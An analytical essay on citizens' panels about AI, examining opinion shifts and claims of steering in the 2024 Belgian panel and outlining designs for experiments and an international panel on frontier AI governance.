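Organisers steer a panel, deliberately or by accident, when their choices lead members to conclusions they would not have reached after a fuller hearing. Nobody can rerun a finished panel from scratch with the same members and different witnesses, so anyone judging it has to rely on indirect evidence. They can compare members' opinions before and after the panel, and check whether the final text contains demands that developers or the convenor would not want. The Belgian panel of 2024 allows both tests, because its organisers published survey results and two critics attended every session.

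### How opinions changed in Belgium

The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end of the panel. Members rated each statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), and the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union published the averages.

| Statement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 | +1.2 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 | −0.7 |
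| AI is a threat to the employment sector | 2.9 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 | +0.1 |
| AI could offer the country new economic opportunities | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |
| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |
| AI will have a major impact on my professional life | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |

The organisers described the change in trust as "a rise of 26%", which understates the rise in their own figures. An increase from 2.6 to 3.8 is a rise of 46 per cent. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because any averages that round to 2.6 and 3.8 give a rise of at least 41 per cent. The organisers probably divided the 1.2-point increase by the maximum score of 5 instead of by 2.6. This gives 24 per cent with the published averages, and could give 26 per cent with unrounded ones such as 2.56 and 3.84. The French version on the Missions Publiques website has the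 same percentage, so it is not a translation error.

Changes in who answered almost certainly don't explain the 1.2-point rise in trust. Three members dropped out, but even if all three had given AI the lowest trust score, their departure would have raised the average by less than 0.1 points. The organisers did not publish the number of answers or how widely they varied, but if most members answered, chance is very unlikely to have produced a rise this large.

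The largest change, on employment, is hard to reconcile with what members wrote. In their message on work, they warned of lower pay, rising unemployment and a threat to many professions. Yet an average of 1.5 means around half or more completely disagreed that AI threatened the "employment sector". They may have thought good policy would prevent the harm. Some may also have taken the phrase to mean job agencies, since the panel's experts included people from the Flemish employment service. A clearer statement, such as "AI will leave more people without work", would have avoided this doubt.

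The organisers wrote that international research shows opinions of a panel's subject "undergo a positive evolution" during the process. They took the Belgian scores to confirm that panels transform their members, though they added that the figures applied only to this panel. On this interpretation, a more favourable opinion of AI is a sign of success. But if a technology is more dangerous than people realise, a good panel should leave its members more worried.

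### The Swiss exit survey

In Switzerland, 39 of the 40 members completed a questionnaire at the end. The EPFL AI Center reports that, on average, they viewed AI more favourably than before and that the shift was statistically significant. Its final report does not give the size of the shift and refers readers to a separate report on the survey.

Members were also very satisfied with the process. For neutrality, they rated EPFL's team 9.8 out of 11, the team from Demoscan and the University of Geneva 9.4, and the facilitators 10.1. The facilitators scored 9.7 for taking opposing arguments into account. Satisfaction with the final report averaged 10.4, and nobody gave it a negative rating.

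### Why learning and steering look alike

In the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, Nenad Stojanović, a co-founder of Demoscan, describes a citizens' assembly as a way to turn "intuitive opinion into reflective judgment". That may have happened in both countries. Someone whose idea of AI comes from films may become less afraid after seeing what current systems do. But someone who hears mainly about useful applications will probably become less afraid too, and both will give the same answers in an exit survey.

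Opinions can also change for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Members may feel grateful to their hosts or want to give the answer they think the organisers hope for. Some may have gained confidence. One Belgian member, Bavo, said he arrived "a bit scared", unsure how the panel would go, and was proud of himself by the third weekend, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). FPS Foreign Affairs also praises members for overcoming their apprehensions about a complex subject. People who feel more able to understand AI may report less worry about it without having changed their minds about any particular danger.

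*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes a Norwegian deliberative poll with a control group. Participants discussed using AI to reallocate refugees, help people on welfare into work and inform parole decisions. They were more supportive of these uses overall after learning about them. The control group makes it likely that the event caused the change, rather than something in the news that week, but it cannot show whether different facts would have had a different effect.

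Participants in Meta's 2023 forum also became more favourable to AI in general. *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, by Arnesen, Tai and Serban, notes that earlier research had found the same effect, and examines whether it differs between demographic groups in the forum's data. Opinion has therefore moved in the same direction on panels convened by a company, a government and a university. This may be because people generally like AI better once they understand it, or because most organisers introduce AI through its useful applications. Nate Soares's 2026 talk at Harvard gives some support to the second explanation, because the audience heard mainly about extinction and became more alarmed.

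Members' ratings of neutrality cannot establish whether a panel was steered, because a subtly steered panel may receive almost the same ratings as a fair one. Members can tell if a facilitator is rude or favours one side, but they are less likely to notice that a witness is missing, because they know the subject mainly through the panel's programme. The Swiss members could rate EPFL as neutral without knowing that it had helped to build Apertus.

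If 90 per cent of fair panels and 80 per cent of subtly steered ones receive high ratings for neutrality, a high rating is only weak evidence that a panel was fair. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the chance that the panel was fair from 50 per cent to 53 per cent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.8)). A low rating would be more informative, because it would reduce the chance to 33 per cent (0.1/(0.1 + 0.2)).

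Organisers could make exit surveys more useful by asking members which views they had expected to hear but did not, and whom they would still like to question. A short quiz would also help if half its facts were favourable to AI and half unfavourable. Members should improve on both halves after a balanced programme, but would probably improve mainly on one after a one-sided programme.

### The citizenwashing thesis

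The content of a panel's report offers a different kind of evidence. Petit and Oleart use it in their argument that the Belgian panel and the European panel on virtual worlds were both cases of citizenwashing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Large technology companies lobby heavily on EU digital policy, including the AI Act, so the policy partly reflects their interests.
2. Organisers build a panel around that policy. They ask how a technology should develop and take for granted that it will.
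3. During the sessions, organisers choose the experts, decide how members first meet the technology, and limit which examples members can discuss.
4. The members' text then largely agrees with existing policy, especially on investment and competitiveness.
5. Institutions present the text as the voice of everyday citizens, which gives public approval to a policy that companies helped to shape.

Petit and Oleart accept that a panel may agree with existing policy for good reasons. They object when the companies that influenced the policy also influence what the panel hears. They are open to deliberation but want it to involve trade unions, political parties and civil society, so that panel members encounter real political conflict.

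The evidence comes mainly from direct observation. Both authors attended all three sessions of both panels, took notes in the plenary meetings and observed as many small groups as they could. They interviewed organisers and talked informally with moderators and members. One author sorted the recommendations into themes and the other reviewed the result. They also built a database of the experts, grouped by organisation and sector. Petit works at VUB, as did two of the people on the official list of Belgian experts.

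The method has weaknesses, some of which the authors acknowledge. They could observe only the French-speaking groups in Belgium, although 35 of the 60 members spoke Dutch. They think this mattered little, because many sessions were plenary meetings with interpreters and the two language groups put forward similar ideas. But a dispute inside a Dutch-speaking group might never have reached the plenary. Reviewing a colleague's coding is also a weaker check than having two people code the text separately and compare results.

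Readers should be careful with the organisers' account too. When describing a test of AI transcription during the panel, the organisers and Petit and Oleart each mentioned the part that suited their general view. Petit and Oleart call the test unsuccessful, while the organisers praise its consistent, high-quality results. The organisers' own details partly support both accounts. Recordings from laptops on the tables were sometimes too poor to transcribe, but those from individual microphones worked very well.

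### What the nine Belgian messages contain

The table lists the measures from each message that would help companies that build or sell AI and those that would restrict them or cost them money.

| Message | Would help companies | Would restrict them or cost them money |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training for employees in using AI | Possibly a "robot tax" to pay for the training |
| Learning to deal with AI | AI in school curricula | Permission and payment for artists whose work AI draws on; a minimum age for some applications |
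| Economy and power | Incentives for private investors; tax only on profits from using AI | Action against monopolies |
| Research | Substantial investment; computing infrastructure for companies | No access for companies to health data |
| Environment | Rewards for developers who reduce their climate impact | Financial penalties for suppliers whose applications fail an assessment |
| Deepfakes | None | High-risk classification; a data verification fund that companies would pay for |
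| Europe's position in the world | More public and private investment; faster political decisions | Forced withdrawal of systems that break the rules; EU checks on training data |
| Global agreements | Keeping up the pace of development in Europe | Global rules on ethics, climate and social justice |
| Human control | Some uses in medicine and defence | People involved throughout important decisions; no prescriptions by AI alone |

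The calls for investment are strong evidence that the text suits the industry. Members wanted governments and private funds to put more money into AI, and suggested relaxing the law on public investment for everything related to it. They repeated an estimate that Europe would need several hundred billion euros to compete, without naming its source. They also wanted politicians to decide faster on both laws and investment, and faster laws would not always help companies.

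The structure of the text also supports the thesis. Members divided most messages into an observation, a key message, a vision and "avenues to explore". The calls to invest in research and in AI development appear as key messages, while the power to remove systems from the market, the checks on training data and the penalties for environmentally harmful applications appear only as avenues to explore. A politician in a hurry could read only the key messages and miss these restrictions.

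Some subjects are missing altogether. Petit and Oleart point out that the panel did not discuss the poorly paid workers, mostly in the global South, whose labour AI depends on, and the text does not mention them. Members wanted help for people whose jobs would change, but proposed no right for employees to be consulted before their employer introduces AI. No message addresses whether Europe should stop or pause developing more capable systems. If the thesis is right, the lack of trade unions and critical civil society groups on the witness list would lead to gaps like these.

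But the text also contains demands that a developer trying to influence the panel would have been unlikely to choose. Members called monopolies in AI a possible danger to democracy and unsustainable in the long run. They wanted the EU to classify deepfakes as high risk, which the AI Act it had just agreed did not do, and to punish people who make or distribute illegal ones. They mostly favoured making polluters pay for AI's environmental damage, while taking into account its benefits to society. They also proposed a European search engine and social network to keep personal data from going to China or the United States.

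Petit and Oleart describe the economic proposals as dominated by private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business, with little attention to ethical, social or environmental effects. This is only partly fair. Members did want to tax only profits to avoid holding back companies' growth, but they also considered a universal basic income and worried about how to fund social security if fewer people worked. They wanted member states to harmonise their taxes to avoid competing with one another. One of the nine messages is entirely about the environment.

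It also matters which companies would benefit. Petit and Oleart argue that the panels built support for policies that serve big technology companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most of the Belgian members' investment plans were meant to create European rivals to such companies. American suppliers might still gain by renting data centres to European firms, but they are very unlikely to have asked for a publicly backed competitor.

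The panel's text fits the interests of its convenor, the Belgian government, better than those of an American company. In the introduction to the final report, the government said its EU presidency wanted to strengthen Europe's competitiveness and strategic autonomy by digitising industry with technologies such as AI. Members asked for much the same in their message on Europe's position in the world. If anyone steered the panel towards investment, it was more likely the government.

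Even this explanation has a problem, because members rated the statement that AI could offer economic opportunities 4.9 out of 5 on average both before and after the panel. People who arrive with this belief may well recommend investment whatever the organisers do. The volunteers may have been unusually enthusiastic, or the belief may have been common in Belgium at the time.

### From process to cause

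Petit and Oleart make a good case that the Belgian process favoured the development of AI. The strongest evidence is their account of the organisers changing the experts for the last weekend because members had been too critical. If it is accurate, the organisers tried to influence members' opinions, but it does not show that they succeeded. Members might have written the same text after hearing the original experts, or one more favourable to AI after hearing trade unionists whose arguments they found weak.

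Observers cannot establish whether a panel was steered without a comparison group. A researcher who sees a promotional demonstration on the first day and a call for investment on the last cannot show that members would have asked for less investment without the demonstration. For the same reason, the organisers cannot show that better understanding caused the rise in trust.

A government can citizenwash without steering the panel. It can use a report that members wrote freely to defend a policy it had already settled, or publicise the panel and ignore its advice. There is little evidence that this happened in Belgium. Petit and Oleart give no example of a politician citing the panel to defend a particular policy. They infer that the text was never meant to serve a concrete policy objective, because the organisers described it as a message to society. Such a text could still create general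 goodwill towards EU technology policy, but saying so is a weaker charge than saying it won approval for a particular law.

Neither the Belgian foreign ministry nor the firms that ran the panel appear to have published a reply to the paper. The closest thing to a defence is the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's press release *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), issued the day members presented their text. In it, the organisers pointed to a gap between citizens' concerns and the AI Act, citing deepfakes and the environment as examples. A government that wanted only praise for the Act would probably have emphasised something else. But admitting the gap carried little risk, because the EU institutions had already agreed on the Act.

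The organisers could answer the most serious charge with documents they probably still have. They could publish the original list of experts for the third weekend, the final list, and their messages explaining the changes. They could also publish each member's survey answers, without names, so researchers could see whether trust rose among nearly everyone or only among those who had distrusted AI at first.

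Any account of whether a panel was steered should include the commercial interests of the firms that ran it. Petit and Oleart report that Missions Publiques, which helped to run both panels, had lobbied the European Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds. A firm that sells citizens' panels benefits when members are satisfied and the convenor likes the result, so it has a reason to avoid open conflict even if it has no interest in promoting AI.

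### Experiments that varied the experts

In March 2021, researchers in Finland tested the influence of experts on a panel about Covid-19 restrictions. Seventy people took part online over a weekend. Some questioned health experts before experts in law and social science, and the others heard them in the opposite order. The researchers expected health experts to increase support for restrictions, legal and social experts to reduce it, and whichever experts spoke first to have more influence. They found no systematic effect of either the experts' field or the order.

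This is reassuring about the order of speakers, but less so about the choice of speakers. All the Finnish participants eventually heard both kinds of expert, whereas the Belgian members never heard from some groups. The Finnish participants had also lived through a year of the pandemic, so they could compare what experts told them with their own experience. Few members of an AI panel could do the same with claims about unreleased models. With only about 35 people in each half, the researchers could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

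One project can include several panels on the same subject, like the Scottish wind-farm juries that Roberts and colleagues studied. But those juries met in different places, so a difference between their conclusions could have come from local opinion as well as the witnesses. Researchers would have to assign people to panels at random to isolate the witnesses' influence.

### A study that could settle it

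Researchers could recruit volunteers by lot and then use a second draw to place each of them in one of four groups:

- a group that hears witnesses mainly from companies, universities and public bodies, as in Belgium
- a group that hears mainly from trade unions, consumer organisations, digital-rights groups and AI-safety researchers
- a group that hears a combination of the two lists, with the same total speaking time
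- a control group that answers the surveys but hears no witnesses and does not deliberate.

The three deliberating groups would have the same remit, timetable and demonstrations, and facilitators would rotate between them. Everyone would answer the same questions about AI before the panel, at the end and six months later. The last survey would show whether opinions had lasted after the pleasure of taking part had faded. Each deliberating group would also write recommendations, and people who did not know which witnesses the group had heard would count the demands for investment, restrictions and delay. This would give the content test the comparison it lacked in Belgium.

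The combined list is necessary because a difference between the first two groups would show only that the choice of witnesses affects the conclusions, not which list was fair. If people who heard the Belgian-style list reached much the same conclusions as people who heard the combined list, the missing witnesses probably made little difference. If their conclusions differed widely, the Belgian-style list probably steered them, whatever the organisers intended.

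Such a study needs far more than 60 people. A common rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, and *d* is the smallest difference between two groups that the researchers want to detect. The rule gives them an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent level of significance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a standard deviation of one point is a reasonable guess. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, researchers would then need 16 × (1/0.3)², or about 178 people in each group.

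People who deliberate together also influence one another, so their answers are not independent. One persuasive member can sway everyone seated together. To allow for this, researchers multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of people who deliberate together and *r* is the share of the variation in opinions that comes from differences between tables or panels. The figures in the table use an *r* of 5 per cent.

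| Difference to detect, in points | People per witness list if answers were independent | In tables of 10 | In panels of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 93 | 157 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 258 | 436 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 580 | 980 |

If the Belgian organisers had split their 60 members into two panels of 30 with different witnesses, they could have detected only a difference of about 0.7 points or more, even on the optimistic assumption that members answered independently. They would probably have missed the effect of the choice of witnesses if it accounted for half of the 1.2-point rise in trust. With only one panel for each set of witnesses, they also could not have distinguished that effect from the effect of a good facilitator or a forceful member.

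A study with tables of ten would need 258 people for each of the three witness lists and 178 in the control group, or 952 in total, to detect a difference of 0.3 points. If a fifth of them did not answer the final survey, the researchers would have to start with 1,190. That is feasible, since Meta's 2023 forum was larger. Meta and Stanford could have run a version of this experiment by giving random thirds of the participants different experts and briefing material. Because a weekend online differs from six days in Brussels, the researchers should also hold a few longer panels to see whether the results are similar.

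Participants should know from the start that different groups will hear different witnesses. Once the survey six months after the panel is complete, the researchers could let everyone hear the witnesses they had missed and vote again. This would be fairer to participants and provide further evidence, because a large change in the second vote would mean that the missing witnesses had mattered. If the researchers did this straight after the end-of-panel survey, they could no longer use the later survey to compare the original witness lists.

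A convenor with one panel and a small budget can still learn more than the Belgian and Swiss organisers did. In Belgium, 1,170 people volunteered for 60 seats, leaving more than 1,100 without a place. If 600 of them had answered the same questionnaires as the panel, the organisers would have had a control group at almost no cost, and could have detected a panel effect of about 0.4 points after adjusting for the quotas. They could also have repeated the questionnaire after each weekend and used the answers from the end of the second to measure how much of the rise in trust came before the last group of experts spoke.

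## Planning an international panel on frontier AI

A panel drawn from one country can advise its own government, but people everywhere use models built in the United States and China. The English and Belgian members recognised this when they asked for a global governing body and global agreements. Several groups now want an international citizens' panel, but they disagree about who should convene it and whom it should advise. Under every proposal, members would depend on others for facts about unreleased models.

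### The race as a stag hunt

In their September 2026 essay, Landemore and Tang try to explain why developers keep racing even though their own leaders have warned that the race may be too fast. They describe two races, one between companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. The second helps justify the first, because American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying China will win if America slows down.

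People often compare such races to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by breaking an agreement whatever the others do. In such a game, only an authority with power over every player could enforce a slowdown. The hunters in Landemore and Tang's comparison are instead playing a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Rousseau, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as everyone else does.

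An invented example shows how much trust this requires. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races is worth nothing. A company with one rival should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to do the same. A company with five rivals needs all of them to slow down. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 83 per cent sure of each rival, because 0.83<sup>5</sup> is roughly 0.4.

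Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way for each player to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies can be that witness, so they propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both developers and national governments.

The argument depends on how dangerous the players think the race is. Suppose winning is worth 15, but the race carries a risk *r* of ruining everyone. Racing is then worth 15 × (1 − *r*), which is more than the 10 from a shared slowdown whenever *r* is below one-third. A government that put the risk at 5 per cent would race even if it trusted all its rivals. It might not race for a smaller prize. But assurance can only work on players who think a shared slowdown is better than winning.

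### Whether citizens make evaluators more credible

Members of a global assembly could not inspect a data centre themselves, so they would have to rely on evaluators to tell them whether a company had kept to the agreed pace. If the evaluators detect 70 per cent of breaches, members will not hear about the other 30 per cent unless a whistleblower or journalist reveals them. A second, equally good team working independently would raise the detection rate to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²). But if both teams read only documents the developer selected, they would probably miss the same breaches.

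A rival government would therefore learn more from a second team it had helped choose than from a hundred citizens who had listened to the first team. Under their nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia sent their own inspectors to each other's bases instead of relying on assurances from members of the public.

Citizens have more to contribute on the pace itself, because how fast is too fast depends partly on values. Members could also choose the evaluators, take them from several countries and report publicly what a company had refused to show them. People chosen by lot are harder to accuse of protecting a future employer, so their involvement would make the limit and the choice of evaluators more credible, but it would not make the measurements more reliable.

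A slowdown could last for years, but members of a citizens' panel serve for only a few days, so new or returning members would have to keep questioning the evaluators. Keeping the panel independent of governments would also be difficult, because an organiser can hardly recruit randomly chosen people in China without the authorities' consent, and members from many countries would need visas to attend. Yet an assembly without Chinese members would have little influence in Beijing.

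In August, a month before the joint essay, Landemore had proposed starting with the developers. They would use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never be allowed to do. Participants would then deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators. National and local assemblies would follow, and then a final global assembly, which she considers the United Nations (UN) the natural body to convene.

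She has doubts about the first stage herself. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models' answers with those of people surveyed in 88 countries. The models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using several models would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control all the models.

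Another problem with the first stage is that participants who want to know how dangerous AI is before answering will probably ask the chatbot, which is made by a company in the industry they are asking about. This matters less for questions about values, which make up most of the questions Landemore suggests. But later assemblies would start from a draft written by the companies' models, and the assemblies would need their own witnesses and evidence to challenge it.

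### The Citizens' Track at the United Nations

In 2024, Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel in England, set out five templates for global deliberation on AI: a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, a series of dialogues around the world, an online process using collective-intelligence tools, and the addition of AI to panels on other subjects. The first template has the clearest source of facts, since members would begin with a published scientific report. An independent assembly would have to find or commission its own evidence, which would cost more but let members ask about things the scientists left out.

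International panels are feasible. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) mentions a global assembly on climate and food security that had completed its transnational dialogue sessions by March 2026. The assembly's members could draw on decades of published climate science, while members of a panel on frontier AI would have much less to draw on.

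The organisation's newer proposal is a "citizens' track", a permanent link between public deliberation and international AI negotiations. The white paper came out on 6 July 2026, the day the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the proposal, which he developed with three co-authors. Local groups would hold "community assemblies" on AI, and international bodies would create "docking points" where officials must hear and engage with the results. Funders would pay for both the assemblies and the links between them.

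The UN gave the authors a place on the programme, but the published results don't show where the track would connect to the UN process. The authors launched the paper at an official side event and met two days later to work on the next steps. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*, 180 people attended that day, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. People from industry were therefore a small minority of those discussing the track's design.

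The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on AI's benefits and risks, on the gaps between countries, on human rights and the protection of children, and on international cooperation. None of these four points gives citizens' panels a role. The point on international cooperation supports "multistakeholder engagement", but that usually means engagement with organisations. The United Nations counted more than 1,000 stakeholder entities at the Dialogue, along with delegations from 163 countries.

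The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked the UN to identify questions for public deliberation and to invite assemblies around the world to report to that meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must instead hold consultations between governments and agree on priorities before a high-level review in September 2027. They could still accept reports from citizens, but their mandate does not require them to.

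The UN could more easily supply facts. Its scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July, has begun to publish thematic briefs, and must present its findings at every Dialogue. A citizens' panel could start from this material.

A UN panel would also need a remit that governments could accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. Diplomats might well drop "not at all" from the possible answers to get a remit that both the United States and China would sign.

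None of the track's seed funders is an AI company. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) lists them as the university itself, the Swiss foreign ministry, the philanthropic initiative AI Collaborative, and PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI. Four organisations, including Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute, gave staff time and other help. The same partners have compiled a case book of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years, with over 200,000 participants in more than 95 countries. It is useful to anyone designing a panel, but it covers public opinion on AI rather than developers' knowledge.

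The briefing material for the community assemblies seems unfinished. The Citizens' Track on AI website announced workshops for September 2026, one in San Francisco, to design a toolkit for local organisers. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short community conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies, which need different amounts of preparation.

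A shared toolkit would save small groups a lot of work, but if it left out an important argument, every assembly that used it would probably miss it too. A hundred assemblies might then reach the same conclusion, and diplomats could mistake this for a hundred independent judgements. Its developers could reduce the risk by commissioning two or three versions from people who frame the issue differently, and asking each assembly to state which one it used.

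### The Paris coalition

Missions Publiques, which helped to run the Belgian panel, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the Global Coalition for Inclusive AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives*, by two members of Missions Publiques, describes a first round planned for 2025 and 2026. The round would combine local dialogues with a global deliberative poll and involve 10,000 people from over 100 countries. The participants from each country would match its population in age, sex and education.

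With an average of about 100 people per country, the margin of error for a national result would be around 10 percentage points, so the results could show large differences between countries but not small ones.

Switzerland, Britain and France joined the coalition, along with civil society organisations, private companies and academic partners. Its first activity was a student assembly of nearly 70 people, organised by the École normale supérieure in Paris and Yale University. No results from the global poll appear to have come out by early December 2026. The launch announcement does not name a funder or the people who would write the briefing material, so it is unclear whether the companies that joined would influence the funding or the briefing material.

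Stanford's forum with six companies in November 2025 is one possible model, though the university's Freeman Spogli Institute does not present it as part of the coalition's plan. If the coalition used the same arrangement for its global poll, developers would be partners in a consultation on how to govern them.

Another organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, has already reached the coalition's target for participants. *Democracy and AI* reports that the project ran six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries, using AI to facilitate and translate. Giving that many people time to question opposing witnesses is much harder than consulting them, since even one hour for each table of ten would mean 1,000 separate sessions.

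| Proposal | Main source of facts about frontier AI | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang's global assembly | Evaluators with access to developers | Published essay |
| Landemore's staged consultation | Developers' models at first, then witnesses at assemblies | Published essay |
| Citizens' Track | A shared toolkit, and possibly the UN's scientific panel | White paper, case book and design workshops |
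| Paris coalition | Briefing material by unnamed authors | Student assembly |

### The case for local panels

Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz make the opposite case, which they call "AI localism". They argue that people close to a system already in use know its effects first hand. A nurse knows which alarms from a hospital's software are false, and a parent knows what happened after a school's program flagged their child as a cheat. Neither has to ask the developer. A local panel can also hear from the people who bought the system, and a city can demand information from the supplier as a condition of the next contract. Few international bodies have this bargaining power.

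For most uses of AI, drawing on local experience is a better way to get facts than any of the international proposals. It works badly for frontier models because nobody outside the company has experience of an unreleased one. People close to the damage may not know about it either. Services Australia ran the portal involved in the Medicare breach but learned of the breach from OpenAI. Local experience also helps little in judging a catastrophe that has never happened, and a town cannot license a developer in another country.

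A convenor can combine local and international panels by inviting members of the local panels to testify before the international one. They would know how earlier promises about AI had turned out in practice, which would help the international panel judge new ones.

### An illustration of one panel

The outline below is an example, and a convenor with different aims should change the numbers. It assumes that the panel has an open remit on whether governments should allow more capable AI models, and that its four possible answers include "not yet" and "not at all".

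| Choice | Illustrative number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Funders | At least four, none paying more than a quarter and none a developer | If one withdraws, the panel keeps three-quarters of its budget |
| Members | 120, at 12 tables of ten | With random selection, there is only a 5 per cent chance of having no member who holds a view shared by one person in 40 |
| Days | 12, in three blocks of four | Twice as long as in Belgium, to allow for interpretation and disputed technical claims |
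| Breaks | Six weeks between blocks | Two weeks for written answers, then four for outsiders to check them |
| Technical staff | Six | Enough to examine one major question at each of three developers |
| Follow-up | 30 members, for two days every six months over two years | A slowdown needs continuing scrutiny, and 30 people would include someone with a view held by one in ten about 96 per cent of the time |

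If organisers divided the 120 seats by population, India and China would have about 21 each and the United States five. Most small countries would have none. Organisers could draw 120 locations at random, weighted by population, and then recruit one person near each one. Votes should be secret, because some members may have reason to fear their governments.

Twelve days of six hours give 72 hours. Witnesses would have 24 of them. Members would spend 36 hours in discussion without witnesses, because drafting a text in many languages is slow. The remaining 12 hours would go to trying out AI tools, practising how to judge evidence, and voting. The witnesses' time could be divided like this:

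| Witnesses | Hours | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researchers and evaluators who disagree about the danger | 5 | 21% | 90 minutes on each of three questions (whether developers will build far more capable AI, whether people would lose control of it, and whether anyone could stop it), plus half an hour on the range of estimates |
| People affected by AI, including members of local panels | 4 | 17% | Eight speakers for half an hour each, so that every continent with members can have at least one |
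| Developers | 3 | 13% | One hour each for an American, a Chinese and one other developer |
| Government officials | 2 | 8% | One hour each for the United States and China, which have the most power over the pace |
| Advocates of the four answers | 2 | 8% | Half an hour for each answer |
| Witnesses whom members choose | 8 | 33% | One-third of the time, held back until members know what is missing |

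The estimate of six technical staff is based on METR's study of Anthropic, which took 27.5 person-weeks for one question at one company. At that rate, one question at three companies would take 82.5 person-weeks, or about 14 weeks for six people. If the staff started three months before the first block, they would have 19 weeks before the second, not counting the first block. That would leave five weeks for members' own questions. No more than two of the staff should come from the same country. At €200,000 per person per year, employing all six for nine months would cost €900,000.

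No treaty gives the panel rights to information, so those rights would rest on agreements. Three months before the first block, each developer would receive a letter with ten questions, few enough for a company to take each one seriously. Two of the technical staff would read any confidential document. At least one of them would be from outside the developer's country, so that a rival government would not have to rely on the developer's compatriots.

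Companies will often refuse to share confidential documents. Anthropic would not give even British MPs the unredacted METR report, so it is unlikely to show it to an international team that may include someone from China. If a company refuses, the panel would use the most cautious credible estimate and mark every recommendation that depends on it.

The publication rules should let outsiders correct mistakes while members can still act on the corrections. Organisers would publish the witnesses' names and interests 30 days before the first block, which leaves time to object and find replacements. They would publish every question and answer within 14 days of each block, four weeks before the next. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a proposal for parallel citizens' juries on advanced AI, includes an open ledger of every hearing, which this panel could adopt for everything except confidential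 documents. The convenor would receive the final report at the same time as the public, so that it could not ask for changes, and would reply within 90 days, long enough for ministries to consult one another.

An organiser with money and staff in early January 2027 could prepare for four months, open the first block in the week of the UN's second Dialogue and finish in mid-August, just before the September review. Few organisers could move that fast, and rushing the choice of witnesses would do more harm than missing the review.

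If money is short, the convenor should cut the number of members before cutting technical staff. Halving the panel from 120 members to 60 would raise the chance of missing a view shared by one person in 40 from 5 to 22 per cent. Without technical staff, all 120 members would have to judge the developers' claims with no one working for them who could check the evidence.
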